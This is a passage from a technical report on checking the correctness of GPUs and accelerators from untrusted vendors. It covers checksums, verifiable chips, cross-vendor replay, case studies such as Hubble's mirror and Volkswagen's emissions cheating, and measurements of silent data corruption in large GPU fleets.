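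Running more rounds does little to catch errors below the tolerance. Veit planted single errors of various sizes and ran 20 rounds on each. Errors half the size of the tolerance always passed, and errors one and a half times its size never did. Ji and colleagues propose drawing r from the bell curve instead of tossing coins, which makes large errors harder to miss. By their formula, an error ten times the tolerance passes one round about 8% of the time, but an error one third of the tolerance still passes 99.7% of the time. Small accidental errors may do little harm to a model that already tolerates rounding, but a saboteur who knows the tolerance can keep every change below it.

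Checking the result before the chip rounds it allows a smaller tolerance. Many accelerators multiply bfloat16 numbers but add up the products in 32-bit form. Gao, Hua and Chen (2026) report in *V-ABFT* that computing the checksum from those 32-bit totals makes it about 1,000 times more sensitive than using the rounded output. Lei and colleagues use the same idea in ByteDance's training runs. It works well against accidental faults, but the totals exist only inside the chip, so the buyer has to trust that the chip wasn't built to falsify them.

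### Proofs from an untrusted chip

In 2016, Riad Wahby and co-authors extended this approach to other calculations in a proposal called Verifiable ASICs. An ASIC is a chip designed for one task. Their example is a government that trusts only a factory with old technology, whose chips may cost far more and run far more slowly than those from a leading foreign factory. The government could have the foreign factory make a fast chip that does the calculation and supplies a proof, and have the trusted factory make a slow chip that checks the proof.

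*Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), the follow-up paper, describes how this works. Engineers first write the calculation as layers of additions and multiplications modulo a large prime. The slow chip uses random weights to combine all the outputs into one number. It then exchanges messages with the fast chip to reduce the claim about this number to a similar claim about the previous layer. They repeat this for each layer until they reach a claim about the inputs, which the slow chip can check itself. A false answer passes only if the random choices happen to hide it, which is extremely unlikely whatever the fast chip does.

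Wahby and colleagues estimate that producing a proof with the best general-purpose methods takes at least ten million times as much computation as the calculation itself. The 2016 design, Zebra, used a method that needs less computation but handles a narrower class of calculations. The published accounting for Zebra left out the preparation needed for each new calculation. The design assumed that the results of that preparation would arrive on hard drives delivered daily, which the 2017 paper calls "preposterous".

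The analysis of the 2017 design, Giraffe, includes all overhead. In simulations, Giraffe used less energy than doing everything on the slow chip once it ran about 30 identical calculations in parallel. It could also handle calculations 500 times larger than Zebra could. But it still needs a large technological gap between the two chips, and calculations that fit naturally into layers of additions and multiplications.

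Later designs produce other kinds of proof faster. Daftardar, Reagen and Garg (2024), in *SZKP*, report a chip design that produces a complete proof more than 400 times faster than a central processor. *ZK-Tracer* (2026) describes a circuit that speeds up one stage of proof production by an average factor of 1,829. Both figures compare the hardware with software doing the same proof work, not with the bare calculation. A 400-fold speedup on a ten-million-fold overhead would still leave a 25,000-fold overhead. Such proofs may suit a small, critical calculation, but they would take too much computation for the car manufacturer to use them for training.

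### Repeating the work on another vendor's hardware

A simpler option is to repeat a job on another company's accelerator and compare the results. The second run takes at least as much computation as the first, but it checks every operation, not only matrix multiplications. If the results agree, a defective chip, a design mistake or a faulty library from one vendor is unlikely to have changed them. The two runs can still share an error in the buyer's own program or in a software framework that both vendors support.

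The results will rarely match bit for bit, because rounding makes the order of additions matter. In 32-bit floating point, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million, so subtracting 100 million afterwards leaves 0, while subtracting it first leaves 1. Each vendor divides long sums among its arithmetic units differently, and some programs add in a different order on every run. Veit cites a measurement in which forcing a fixed order slowed one step of training by up to 37.9%. Even with a fixed order, exact agreement is realistic only between GPUs of the same model, which share any design mistake.

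Software differences complicate the comparison further. Veit reports that Wen and colleagues ran 87,840 variants of AI models on five makes of accelerator. The final outputs disagreed with those of an NVIDIA H200 in 0.2% of cases on AMD's chip, 0.4% on Intel's, 5.1% on Huawei's and 14.1% on Apple's. They traced some of the disagreements to faulty software operations, including one on NVIDIA's side. A disagreement is therefore a reason to investigate, but the buyer can't tell from it alone which product is wrong.

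Comparing whole training runs is even less useful, since tiny differences grow. In another experiment that Veit cites, researchers trained 1,000 models without forcing a fixed order and got 1,000 different sets of final weights, although training appeared to go equally well each time. A better method is to replay one step at a time from the same saved starting point and compare both accelerators with a more precise calculation on a central processor. Veit made this kind of comparison for single multiplications with n = 16,384. The NVIDIA and AMD chips each differed from the 64-bit answer by about 0.0002 on average and 0.005 at most. A chip with much larger errors would stand out.

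### Limits of checking results

All these methods test only whether an answer is right, so they can't detect firmware that returns correct products while copying the car manufacturer's images to a hidden part of memory or sending them over the network. They also can't detect a shutdown function that does nothing until someone sends the right command, because it doesn't change any entry of C before then.

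The checks also cover only the calculations the buyer applies them to. They can miss a fault in the circuits that move data between GPUs, or in an operation other than matrix multiplication. If such a fault corrupts A before both the multiplication and the check, the check will pass even though the GPU multiplied the wrong numbers. The buyer can prevent this by keeping a separate copy of the inputs on the trusted processor.

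Checking live work has one advantage over acceptance tests when a hardware Trojan waits for a trigger. The buyer can catch the Trojan when it acts, without knowing the trigger, if it corrupts a product that the buyer checks by more than the tolerance. The accelerator is already in service by then, so the buyer needs to hold back each result until the check has finished.

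## Case reports: wrong test equipment and products that behave differently under test

A buyer can use arithmetic to check a matrix multiplication done on another company's processor, but someone has to measure the shape of a lens or the pollution from a car. The result depends on the instrument and on whether the product behaves the same way during the measurement as it does in use.

### The Hubble Space Telescope's mirror

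NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope on 24 April 1990 and found within two months that it would not focus properly. The specification required 70% of a star's light to fall within a radius of 0.1 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree), but that much light spread over a radius of 0.7 arcseconds. A board of investigation traced the fault to the 2.4-metre-wide main mirror, which was too flat away from its centre. According to NASA's *The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report* (1990), the error was ten times the specified tolerance.

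NASA bought the mirror from Perkin-Elmer, an American optics company that also made the instrument used to test it.

To shape a telescope mirror, opticians reflect light off the surface, work out where the shape is wrong, polish those places and repeat. A mirror shaped like part of a sphere is easy to test because light from the centre of the sphere reflects straight back from every point on the mirror. But a large telescope needs a slightly different curve, which is much harder to test.

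A null corrector solves this problem. It is a set of lenses or mirrors in the light path that bends the light so that a correctly curved mirror looks spherical. The optician combines the returning light with a reference beam to produce stripes called fringes. Straight fringes mean that the mirror matches the null corrector, and curved fringes show where it needs more polishing. If the null corrector is built incorrectly, a mirror that produces straight fringes has the wrong shape.

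Perkin-Elmer's main instrument, the reflective null corrector, contained two small mirrors and a lens. Its designers could calculate the template from the dimensions of these parts and the distances between them, which had to be correct to within 10 micrometres.

Technicians set the position of the lens with a metering rod, a metal bar of known length with polished ends. They were supposed to focus a beam of light on the top of the rod, use the reflection to line the rod up with a fixed point, and then bring the lens up to the bottom of the rod. To keep the beam centred, they covered the top of the rod with a cap that had a small hole in the middle. The cap had a non-reflecting coating, so that only light that hit the rod through the hole would reflect back.

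Some of the coating had broken away next to the hole. The operator apparently focused on this shiny patch of the cap, which was 1.3 mm above the end of the rod. The rod and the lens therefore both sat 1.3 mm too low, which was 130 times the permitted error. The problem was visible during assembly, because the adjusting screws could not move the lens far enough. The technicians inserted spacers to make more room and carried on.

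Perkin-Elmer then polished the mirror to match the wrong template. By the company's own test, the fit was better than 0.014 wavelengths of the test light, which beat the contract's requirement.

The board was able to measure the misplaced lens in 1990 because the instrument was still at the top of its test tower, unchanged since the work ended. It measured the lens in two ways, and the size and direction of the error explained the blurred images. The board is less certain about the cap because it could not find the assembly records. When it repeated the procedure with the original equipment, it found that the mistake was easy to make, and it calls that mistake the most likely cause.

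### The warnings at Perkin-Elmer

The mirror passed because it shared an error with the main instrument, but two other instruments at Perkin-Elmer revealed the fault.

One instrument was an inverse null corrector, a device that imitates the reflection from a perfect mirror. Technicians placed it below the main instrument to align the equipment. The fringes should have been straight but were curved, and the same pattern appeared each time the technicians tested the mirror. The company's optical division blamed the inverse null corrector.

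The other was a refractive null corrector, made only of lenses. Opticians had used it in the early stages of polishing and used it again in 1981 to measure the curvature at the centre of the finished mirror. It also showed the error, but the division dismissed this result too because it considered the instrument less precise than the main one.

These instruments were less precise, but still precise enough to detect the error in the mirror. The board calculated that the refractive instrument was accurate to 0.02 wavelengths and the inverse one to 0.14. The mirror's error was about 0.4 wavelengths. An independent check doesn't need to match the main instrument's precision to catch a gross mistake in it. In the camera example, a ruler accurate to half a millimetre can show that a 100 mm line reads as 99 mm.

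The staff also had reason to take the two results seriously together, because the two instruments had different designs and both showed the same kind of distortion. If the main instrument had been right, both of the others would have had to be wrong in a similar way. Rodney's *Hubble Space Telescope SRM&QA Observations and Lessons Learned* includes the opinion of outside optical consultants that a proper comparison would have revealed discrepancies "too large to ignore".

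Some members of the optical division were worried at the time. Their concerns reached the division's manager but apparently went no further, and the scientists who had designed the instruments didn't see the results. The quality inspectors were not optical experts, and a coded lock kept them out of the room where technicians assembled the main instrument. The written procedures mostly didn't state what a correct result would look like, so inexperienced staff had no way to recognise a bad one.

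### A plan with a single test

Perkin-Elmer told NASA in its proposal that it would rely entirely on the reflective null corrector, and NASA accepted this. The plan depended on measuring the corrector's parts and spacings very carefully. The board found no record that anyone had certified the corrector by these measurements, and nobody checked its dimensions after the first assembly.

The designers had intended such checks to be easy. On an earlier, 1.5-metre demonstration mirror, technicians could insert the metering rods into the assembled instrument at any time. The larger mirror needed a longer rod. Perkin-Elmer made it in one piece, so it could not be inserted without taking the instrument apart, a problem that a two-piece rod would have solved.

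Testing the whole telescope before launch as accurately as the specification required would have taken one or two additional mirrors at least as large as the main one, and would have cost about as much as the telescope's entire optical assembly. But a much cruder test could have caught an error this large. Late in the project, an advisory group recommended simple tests for gross errors. The managers did not seriously consider these tests, mainly because they didn't believe such a mistake was possible, and partly because the project was already late and over budget.

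NASA was concerned about how difficult the mirror would be to make, so it also paid Eastman Kodak to make a spare, using different methods and two of Kodak's own null correctors. The board had every reason to believe that the spare had the correct shape. NASA could have used Kodak's mirror or instruments to check the Perkin-Elmer mirror, but it chose the Perkin-Elmer mirror for the flight without doing so. The telescope's smaller secondary mirror, also made by Perkin-Elmer, went through two independent tests during manufacture and met its specification.

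NASA draws several lessons about critical measurements:

- The project manager must understand how accurate each critical measurement is. Perkin-Elmer's engineers called the main instrument "certified" and the other two "uncertified", but never defined the terms.
- If a single instrument decides whether a product is acceptable, it needs the same records and reviews as the product. NASA's contract treated the null corrector as ordinary test equipment, so no rule required Perkin-Elmer to keep its records.
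- Staff should write down test results and explain any that disagree. Formal defect reports at Perkin-Elmer covered the mirror's glass and coating, but, as Rodney found, not the equipment that measured its shape.
- Quality inspectors need a way to report to top management that doesn't go through the project they are inspecting.

Buyers of cameras or accelerators can apply these lessons by asking the vendor when anyone last checked the test equipment, what they checked it against, and whether any other instrument has ever given a different result. Turning such lessons into habits is harder. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that federal investigators still found NASA's testing fragmented and poorly supervised a year later, including the testing of a camera meant to correct Hubble's blurred images.

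### Volkswagen's emissions software

Perkin-Elmer used a faulty instrument without intending to deceive anyone, while Volkswagen's cars changed their behaviour during tests in a laboratory whose instruments were accurate.

To sell a car in the United States, a manufacturer needs a certificate from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The application includes results from a standard emissions test, in which the car follows a published pattern of speeds on rollers. According to a plea agreement between the U.S. Department of Justice and IAV, a German engineering company half owned by Volkswagen, supervisors at Volkswagen realised in 2006 that they could not design a diesel engine that both met new American limits on nitrogen oxides and appealed to enough customers. So they had engineers at Volkswagen and IAV write software to beat the test, sometimes called the "acoustic function" inside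 the companies. Engineers went to California to drive the cars and make sure the software worked.

Volkswagen's software recognised emissions tests from clues that a buyer might never think of. Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests* quotes the EPA's list, which includes steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. Steering wheel position is a clue because nobody steers a car on test rollers. When the clues matched a test, the software turned the emission controls fully on. In normal driving it reduced them, and nitrogen oxide emissions rose to as much as 40 times the limit, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

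Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by testing three diesel cars on the road for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014, *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*). They attached a portable meter to the exhaust pipe and drove each car on several routes in California, including motorways, city streets and mountain roads.

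The report doesn't name the cars, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two with the highest emissions as Volkswagens. The first emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the second 5 to 20 times. But in the standard test, at a laboratory belonging to California's air regulator, the first emitted 0.022 grams per kilometre and the second 0.016, both under the limit of 0.043.

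Thompson and colleagues had already checked the portable meter's gas sensors against mixtures of known concentration, and its flow meter against a device traceable to NIST. They then ran it beside the laboratory's own equipment while the second Volkswagen was on the rollers. For nitrogen oxides, the portable meter read 19% lower than the laboratory equipment on the American test and 5% lower on the European one. Errors of that size can't explain emissions 15 times more than the rules allow.

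The road conditions did not explain the gap either. The researchers started every route with a warm engine, while the laboratory test includes a cold start. Diesel cars normally emit more when cold, so this difference should have made the road results look better. Before choosing the three cars, the researchers had also scanned their engine computers for fault codes and found none, since the emission controls were working as Volkswagen had programmed them.

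Even a road test could have missed the problem if the driving conditions were badly chosen. The second Volkswagen averaged six times the limit on a trip of almost 4,000 km between Los Angeles and Seattle, but stayed below it on flat stretches at a steady 120 km/h.

These results didn't prove that anyone had cheated, because a large difference between laboratory and road emissions can have an innocent cause. The third car in the study met the limit on most routes but emitted about ten times as much in the mountains. The EPA formally accused Volkswagen on 18 September 2015, sixteen months after the study. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Volkswagen AG Pleads Guilty in Connection with Conspiracy to Cheat U.S. Emissions Tests* (2017), the company pleaded guilty in 2017 and agreed to a criminal penalty of $2.8 billion. About 590,000 cars sold in the United States had contained the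 cheating software.

Volkswagen controlled the tests that it submitted for certification, but its cars also passed when California's regulator measured them accurately in its own laboratory. An independent instrument alone would therefore not have been enough to catch the cheating. A published test always has features that firmware can be written to detect, so an independent instrument works better against deliberate cheating when the buyer also makes the test look like ordinary use.

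For the car manufacturer in the earlier example, this means measuring the GPUs' speed and power while they train the real scratch detector, and comparing the figures with those from the vendor's benchmark. The manufacturer doesn't need to know how the firmware would recognise a benchmark. A large gap is a reason to investigate, though it may have an innocent explanation.

### Intel's compiler and a processor benchmark

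Software outside the product can also be tuned to a test. SPEC, the Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation, publishes a set of programs called CPU2017 for comparing processors. Server makers run the programs and submit their scores. SPEC supplies the programs as source code, which a compiler must translate into processor instructions. Intel makes both processors and a compiler.

In 2024, SPEC ruled that some versions of Intel's compiler sped up a document-conversion program in the SPEC CPU 2017 benchmark suite by using advance knowledge of the program and its data. In the ruling, quoted in ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example*, SPEC described the technique as having "narrow applicability". SPEC stopped publishing results that used it and added a warning to those already published. Tom's Hardware's *SPEC invalidates 2600 Intel CPU benchmarks*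 reports that more than 2,600 results were affected.

A comparison of two servers shows the effect. One had a pair of Intel's older 60-core processors and used the compiler with the special technique. The other had a newer pair with nearly the same internal design but higher clock speeds, and used a later compiler without the technique. The newer server was faster in nine of the ten programs but clearly slower in the tenth, the document converter. ServeTheHome estimates that the technique raised the overall score by less than 10%.

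This product also behaved differently under test, but the case is milder than Volkswagen's because the processors did run the program at the published speed. Such techniques also have a reasonable defence, because the document converter is a real application and some other programs may contain similar code. SPEC objected that a benchmark should predict how fast other software will run, and that using a technique that depends on knowing the test in advance makes that prediction unreliable.

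SPEC controlled the programs and the rules, but Intel's control of the compiler was enough to influence the result. SPEC's note doesn't explain how the technique was discovered. Scores on the newer CPU 2026 set still depend on both the compiler and the hardware, and ServeTheHome's *The Case for Compilers* warns that the set is not purely a hardware benchmark. Buyers comparing accelerators should therefore record the compiler and library versions behind every score and run at least one program the vendor has never seen.

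### Graphics cards with missing units

In February 2025, owners of some new NVIDIA graphics cards discovered that parts of the chip were missing or switched off. The GeForce RTX 5090 should have 176 render output units, the circuits that write finished pixels to memory. On some cards, GPU-Z, a free program published by the website TechPowerUp, showed only 168. TechPowerUp reported the first case, and other owners then checked their own cards.

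NVIDIA confirmed the problem, called it a production anomaly and said it had been corrected. The company said the problem affected less than 0.5% of RTX 5090 cards, the Chinese version of that card and the RTX 5070 Ti, and later said it also affected some early RTX 5080 cards. According to NVIDIA, affected cards were about 4% slower in graphics on average and no slower in AI work. It told owners to ask the card's manufacturer for a replacement.

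NVIDIA and the card makers controlled the factory tests, and NVIDIA did not explain how the cards had passed them. Counting the working units was enough to reveal the shortage, but the factory tests most likely never checked for it, since a card with 168 working units still draws a correct picture, only slightly more slowly.

GPU-Z came from outside the company, but it can only read what the card and its driver report. It revealed the missing units because the cards reported the correct number. A vendor that wanted to hide them could have programmed the card to report 176, and the buyer would have needed to measure the speed instead.

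Even a 0.5% rate matters to anyone who buys in quantity. If it had applied to the car manufacturer's 320 GPUs, the chance that at least one was affected would have been 80%. Reading out the number of units on every card takes minutes, so there is little reason to check only a sample.

### Why these cases give no rate

A buyer cannot use these cases to estimate how often vendor instruments fail, because they were reported only after somebody found the defect, and false passes that nobody discovers go unreported.

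Most of the figures in these cases don't show how common the problem is. Two of the three cars in the West Virginia study turned out to contain cheating software, but that doesn't mean two thirds of diesel cars did. The 590,000 cars all came from one group of companies, so they don't show how many manufacturers cheat. SPEC's 2,600 results likewise trace back to a single technique in one company's compiler. Only NVIDIA's figure of less than 0.5% describes a share of products, and it comes from the vendor, which alone has the production records.

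Case reports also favour defects that are easy to notice or that come to light after an accident. Hubble's images were visibly blurred, and anyone could run GPU-Z at home. A GPU that occasionally makes a model slightly worse gives its owner much less reason to investigate. Investigators looked closely at a wrongly calibrated sensor on a Lion Air airliner because the aircraft had crashed in 2018. Even a permanent inspection programme, such as the British centre that evaluated Huawei's network equipment, can report only the flaws it finds.

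For the same reason, the cases probably make outside instruments look more effective than they are. In three of the four, a measurement or tool from outside the vendor exposed the fault. Where no such tool exists, the fault is likely to stay hidden, so there is no case to report.

The Hubble board admitted that its judgments benefited from hindsight. Engineers on any large project dismiss some odd readings, and most of these may well be harmless. The board examined only one project, in which the readings turned out to matter, so its report can't show how often a disagreement between two instruments means that the product is defective. Estimating that would require following up every disagreement across many projects, including those whose products worked.

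## What large GPU fleets show about vendor diagnostics

Companies that run tens of thousands of GPUs can estimate how often a diagnostic passes a defective one, which case reports cannot show. These companies collect enough defective GPUs to run several tests on the same hardware and count how many each test catches. The most detailed figures come from ByteDance, whose engineers published one study in 2025 and two more in July 2026.

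### How a GPU miscalculates without raising an alarm

The circuits in an arithmetic unit store the values on their wires at each tick of a clock, more than a billion times a second. If a signal arrives late, the circuit stores an old value and the answer contains a wrong bit. Signals can be slow from the start because of a manufacturing flaw, or become slow through wear. Zheng and colleagues cite an analysis by the GPU vendor suggesting that heavy computation gradually changes the circuits' resistance until some results are wrong.

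An error may appear only with certain numbers. Adding 1 to 999,999 changes every digit, but adding 1 to 222,222 affects only the last. Binary addition carries in the same way, so a slightly slow adder may give wrong answers only for sums with a long chain of carries.

The usual monitors don't check the arithmetic. GPU memory has error-correcting codes (ECC), which are extra bits that reveal whether a number has changed in storage. If an arithmetic unit produces a wrong number, the memory stores it with extra bits that match, so the check passes. Temperature sensors miss a fault like one slow wire among billions, because it doesn't noticeably change the chip's temperature. Status registers record only errors that some circuit can detect, and Lei and colleagues point out that the arithmetic circuits have fewer built-in checks than the links between chips.

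Zheng and colleagues compared defective GPUs with healthy ones and found no useful difference in hardware error reports, performance counters, status registers, clock speeds or temperatures. The number of ECC errors was unrelated to the number of wrong results. They also ruled out memory as a cause of the wrong results because ECC protects it, but elsewhere at ByteDance, Lei and colleagues found a GPU on which a single bit of a stored number changed before the program read it back, and ECC didn't report it.

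When a wrong result does have a visible effect, it often looks like a software bug. In one of ByteDance's cases, a GPU corrupted some of the data the program used to sort its inputs, and the program crashed later, in code that was correct. In another, the loss, which measures a model's error during training, suddenly jumped. Engineers ran the job ten times from the same saved point, and the loss jumped in six runs, at different steps. A software bug would usually cause the jump at the same step each time. Engineers often spend days or weeks looking for a software bug before they suspect the hardware.

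### ByteDance's defective GPUs

Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's data centres. Thirteen had disrupted real training jobs, and the other ten had failed offline tests in which engineers ran production workloads and checked the results.

Of the cases ByteDance had confirmed, engineers found 25% during burn-in, the stress testing before a GPU enters service. Another 25% appeared within the first two months and 10% within six months. The remaining 40% appeared around a year after deployment.

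Zheng and colleagues conclude that the GPUs wore out, and add that the error rate usually rises once a GPU starts to fail. Other engineers put more weight on manufacturing defects. Semiconductor Engineering's *Silent Data Errors Still Slipping Through The Cracks* attributes about 80% of silent errors to defects missed at the factory. The two explanations are hard to separate because a GPU with a manufacturing defect may run for a year before a job uses the numbers that expose it.

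How a buyer should retest depends on the cause. If GPUs wear out, repeating the same diagnostic every few months can catch new failures. If the flaw was there from the start and the diagnostic never triggers it, the buyer needs a different test. Either way, burn-in found only a quarter of these cases, so a buyer who tests only on delivery will probably miss most of them.

The errors also depended on which kernel (a small program that performs one operation) the GPU was running. Of the 23 GPUs, four first failed in a kernel for matrix multiplication, four in a kernel for models that route data among specialised parts, and three in a kernel for attention, the operation that lets a language model relate words to each other. The remaining twelve first failed in six other kinds of kernel.

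Whether a faulty GPU gave wrong answers also depended on the number format. Zheng and colleagues tested the four GPUs that had failed at matrix multiplication in six formats. All four gave correct answers in both 16-bit floating-point formats, including bfloat16. Two failed in both 32-bit and 64-bit floating point, one failed only in 32-bit, and one failed only in 64-bit. A diagnostic that multiplied matrices only in bfloat16 would have passed all four.

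The researchers also varied the size of the input numbers on three defective GPUs. In 32-bit arithmetic, two gave wrong answers across the whole range. The third failed only for inputs in certain size ranges, with average errors below 0.001. In 64-bit arithmetic, one GPU was always wrong and took 50 times as long as normal, so a simple speed test would have exposed it. These experiments involved only three or four GPUs, so they don't establish how common such faults are.

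### Finding the fault by replay

ByteDance's solution is SDCHunter, the system that compares groups of machines as described earlier. The comparison works only if healthy GPUs produce results that match to the last bit, so ByteDance's engineers fix the order of additions, the random numbers and the pattern of messages between machines. In production, this changed the time per training step by less than 0.01%, compared with the worst case of 37.9% that Veit cites for a single step.

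SDCHunter starts when a job crashes or its loss behaves strangely, and it works in two phases:

1. It divides the job's machines into two halves and gives both the same data. Each half repeats fewer than 100 training steps from the last saved point. The machines pass intermediate results along a chain, and at each handover the software computes a short fingerprint of the numbers. If one group's fingerprints differ from the rest, engineers remove that group and restart the job on the remaining machines. If the two halves disagree and there is no majority, a third set of healthy machines repeats the work.
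2. While the job continues elsewhere, the suspect group and a healthy group repeat the step that went wrong. This time the software takes fingerprints throughout the calculation. The first one that differs identifies the operation and the GPU.

Each phase takes less than an hour. Taking fingerprints after every kernel adds 684% to the running time, so SDCHunter does the detailed comparison only on a small group. Engineers then check the result by running hardware tools on the suspect GPU. If the GPU passes, they replay the original work repeatedly until they can reproduce the error.

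### Comparing the methods

Zheng and colleagues also measured how many of ByteDance's defective GPUs other methods would have caught.

| Method | How it works | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's Extended Utility Diagnostics (EUD) | The vendor's deeper diagnostic package | 30% |
| GPU-Burn | An open-source stress test | 20% |
| PEPPA-X | An academic tool that searches for inputs likely to expose errors | 37.5% |
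| Hardware Sentinel | Meta's method, which looks for patterns in software errors | 17.5% |
| Loss and gradient monitoring | Watches for sudden jumps during training | 25% |
| Optimiser bounds | Checks the training algorithm's internal values against calculated limits | 50% |
| SDCHunter | Replays the real workload | 100% |
| Full data comparison | Records and compares every intermediate result | 100% |

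The percentages can't refer to the 23 GPUs described earlier, since 37.5% of 23 is not a whole number. They all give whole numbers for a set of 40, which is also how many defective GPUs SDCHunter had found when the researchers submitted the paper. If the percentages refer to those 40, NVIDIA's package caught 12, GPU-Burn 8 and PEPPA-X 15.

If these were the same 40 GPUs, SDCHunter's 100% follows from how the researchers assembled the set, which included only GPUs that SDCHunter had found and left out any defective ones it had missed. The confirmation step can also exclude defective GPUs, because a GPU that passes the hardware tools and never repeats its error during replay doesn't count as defective.

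A fairer figure comes from an experiment in which the researchers deliberately changed numbers during training, so they knew how many errors there were. SDCHunter caught 91% of these errors, and monitoring the loss caught 16%. However, planted errors may be easier or harder to catch than real ones. SDCHunter also normally starts its replay only after something looks wrong, so it would usually miss a GPU that makes a model slightly worse without any visible disturbance.

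The choice of GPUs also affects NVIDIA's 30%. The comparison used GPUs that corrupted training, but NVIDIA's package also tests memory, graphics circuits and data links, and may have caught defects there that the comparison didn't include. The 30% is therefore the package's recall for one kind of defect in one company's fleet.

### Why an independent test can do worse

NVIDIA's package caught more of the defective GPUs than GPU-Burn did, so a test written independently of the vendor can be less sensitive than the vendor's own. Zheng and colleagues describe the standard stress tests as intensive loops of matrix multiplication, but most of the 23 GPUs first failed in other operations. NVIDIA says its package multiplies matrices in several number formats, under steady and pulsing loads, and also tests other instructions.

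The evidence for a real difference between NVIDIA's package and GPU-Burn is weak, because the gap is only four GPUs in a set of 40. Even if NVIDIA's package caught all eight that GPU-Burn caught and four more, two equally good tests would produce a split that one-sided about one time in eight. Zheng and colleagues also cite one of NVIDIA's own stress tests for the GPU-Burn figure, so the comparison may not be purely between a vendor's test and an outside one.

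PEPPA-X did slightly better than NVIDIA's package, probably because it searches for inputs that reveal faults instead of repeating a fixed calculation. A buyer choosing an independent test should therefore ask which operations, number formats and values it covers. Independence protects against a shared error or a false report from the vendor, but it doesn't help if the test never triggers the fault.

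### Two figures for the same diagnostic

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025), another ByteDance study, gives a much higher recall for NVIDIA's package, 70%. Lei and colleagues took their figure of about 70% from this paper, so it is not independent confirmation. Wan, Liu and colleagues report the result in a single sentence, without giving the number of GPUs or explaining how the engineers knew which ones were defective.

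In the test by Lei and colleagues described earlier, hours of vendor diagnostics caught only two of eight faulty machines. A diagnostic that catches 70% of defective machines would catch two or fewer of eight randomly chosen ones only about 1% of the time, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation.

They attribute the low figure to the earlier screening, which had already removed the more obvious defects. The same diagnostic can therefore detect 70% of the defective GPUs in a new shipment but only about 25% of those that passed the first time.

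The same effect may account for some of the gap between 70% and Zheng and colleagues' 30%, since most of ByteDance's confirmed cases appeared after burn-in. The studies may also have used different GPU models or versions of the diagnostic. Lei and colleagues describe their diagnostic only as "vendor-provided", so it may not have been the NVIDIA package.

When a GPU that passed on delivery later behaves strangely, the lower recall figures are the better guide for the car manufacturer, and a second pass is little evidence that the GPU is healthy. Recall may be higher for a new shipment, but the 70% figure comes from one sentence without data, which is weak support for planning on it.

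A failing result can also be wrong. Wan and colleagues report that false alarms from NVIDIA's package led engineers to remove healthy machines. In another case, running the package removed a clock-speed setting the engineers had applied, and training slowed. A buyer should therefore record the GPU's settings before a test and check them afterwards.

### Checking GPUs while they work

Lei and colleagues developed AEGIS, which checks results during training instead of waiting for a visible problem. To save memory, training programs often discard intermediate results and recalculate them later. A healthy GPU should produce identical bits both times, so AEGIS compares fingerprints of the two results. It also applies checksums to a sample of matrix multiplications and attention operations. If a checksum looks suspicious, AEGIS repeats part of the calculation when the GPU is idle and raises an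 alarm only if the results differ.

During 35 million GPU-hours, AEGIS found 18 incidents on 13 faulty GPUs. It slowed training by 0.86%. Only three incidents had a visible effect on training, such as a loss that was no longer a valid number. Engineers would probably never have started SDCHunter because of the other fifteen.

These figures amount to about one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. A job on 10,000 GPUs would have one roughly every eight days, while the car manufacturer's 320 GPUs, running continuously, would have one about every eight months. The true rate may be higher, because AEGIS checks only part of the work. It may also fall over time. Thirteen of the incidents occurred in the first half of the period and five in the second, after engineers had removed many of the faulty GPUs.

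A fault appeared in one of 50 identical training runs, and Lei and colleagues traced it to a matrix multiplication, which they then repeated 920,000 times. The correct value was a very large negative number, but the GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large positive number, or infinity.

Another fault affected only one execution unit, one of the many small processors inside a GPU. Its matrix circuits made errors, mostly in groups of four neighbouring numbers, but its ordinary arithmetic circuits gave correct answers for the same inputs. A diagnostic could easily miss this fault if it ran the calculation on the ordinary circuits.

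All 18 incidents that Lei and colleagues observed were intermittent, but this is partly because of how they were detected. AEGIS found twelve of them by comparing two results from the same GPU, so a GPU that made the same mistake both times would have passed. Comparing results between GPUs avoids this problem.

The researchers also looked for incidents that AEGIS had missed. They replayed training jobs and investigated crashes, and found one more faulty GPU, whose error occurred in a part of the model that AEGIS didn't check. They can't rule out other missed incidents. One GPU triggered six weaker warnings over a month, but no offline diagnostic reproduced a fault, so it is still unclear whether the diagnostics passed a faulty GPU.

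### Amazon's study of faulty machines

*Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* covers 15 faulty machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests, which included a short training run with known correct answers. Researchers from Harvard and Amazon paired each faulty machine with a healthy one, trained the same model on both and compared the results. Any two healthy machines produced identical results, so the researchers could attribute every difference to the faulty machine.

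In the most closely monitored experiment, three of the 15 defective machines made no errors at all. Among the other 12, the share of wrong numbers from one part of the model ranged from roughly one in 100 trillion to about 3%. In a second experiment, with a larger model and less monitoring, all 15 showed at least a tiny difference. A defective machine can therefore pass a realistic training run and fail a slightly different one.

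Monitoring the loss would not have exposed the faulty machines either. When the researchers trained models from scratch, the loss on every faulty machine almost matched the loss on the healthy one, even as the models' internal values increasingly differed. One machine made no errors for the first 450 steps and then quickly diverged.

The researchers adapted an existing language model to several question-answering tasks on faulty machines and on a healthy one. Most of the faulty machines produced models about as accurate as the healthy machine's, and the differences in their answers were no larger than those caused by shuffling the training data. But on one machine, an error near the end of training reduced accuracy on a reading test from 91% to zero.

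We can't estimate the recall of the provider's tests from this study, because it included only machines that had failed them. But the study does support repeated testing, because the researchers confirmed that some of the machines were healthy at first and began to fail only after use in training.

### Meta's methods and the vendors' own accounts

Meta combines three methods for finding silent errors. Fleetscanner runs dedicated tests during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Ripple runs tests alongside ordinary work and covers the fleet in days, but its tests have to be short, lasting from milliseconds to seconds. Hardware Sentinel analyses software errors, without running tests, to find processor cores that have more than their share.

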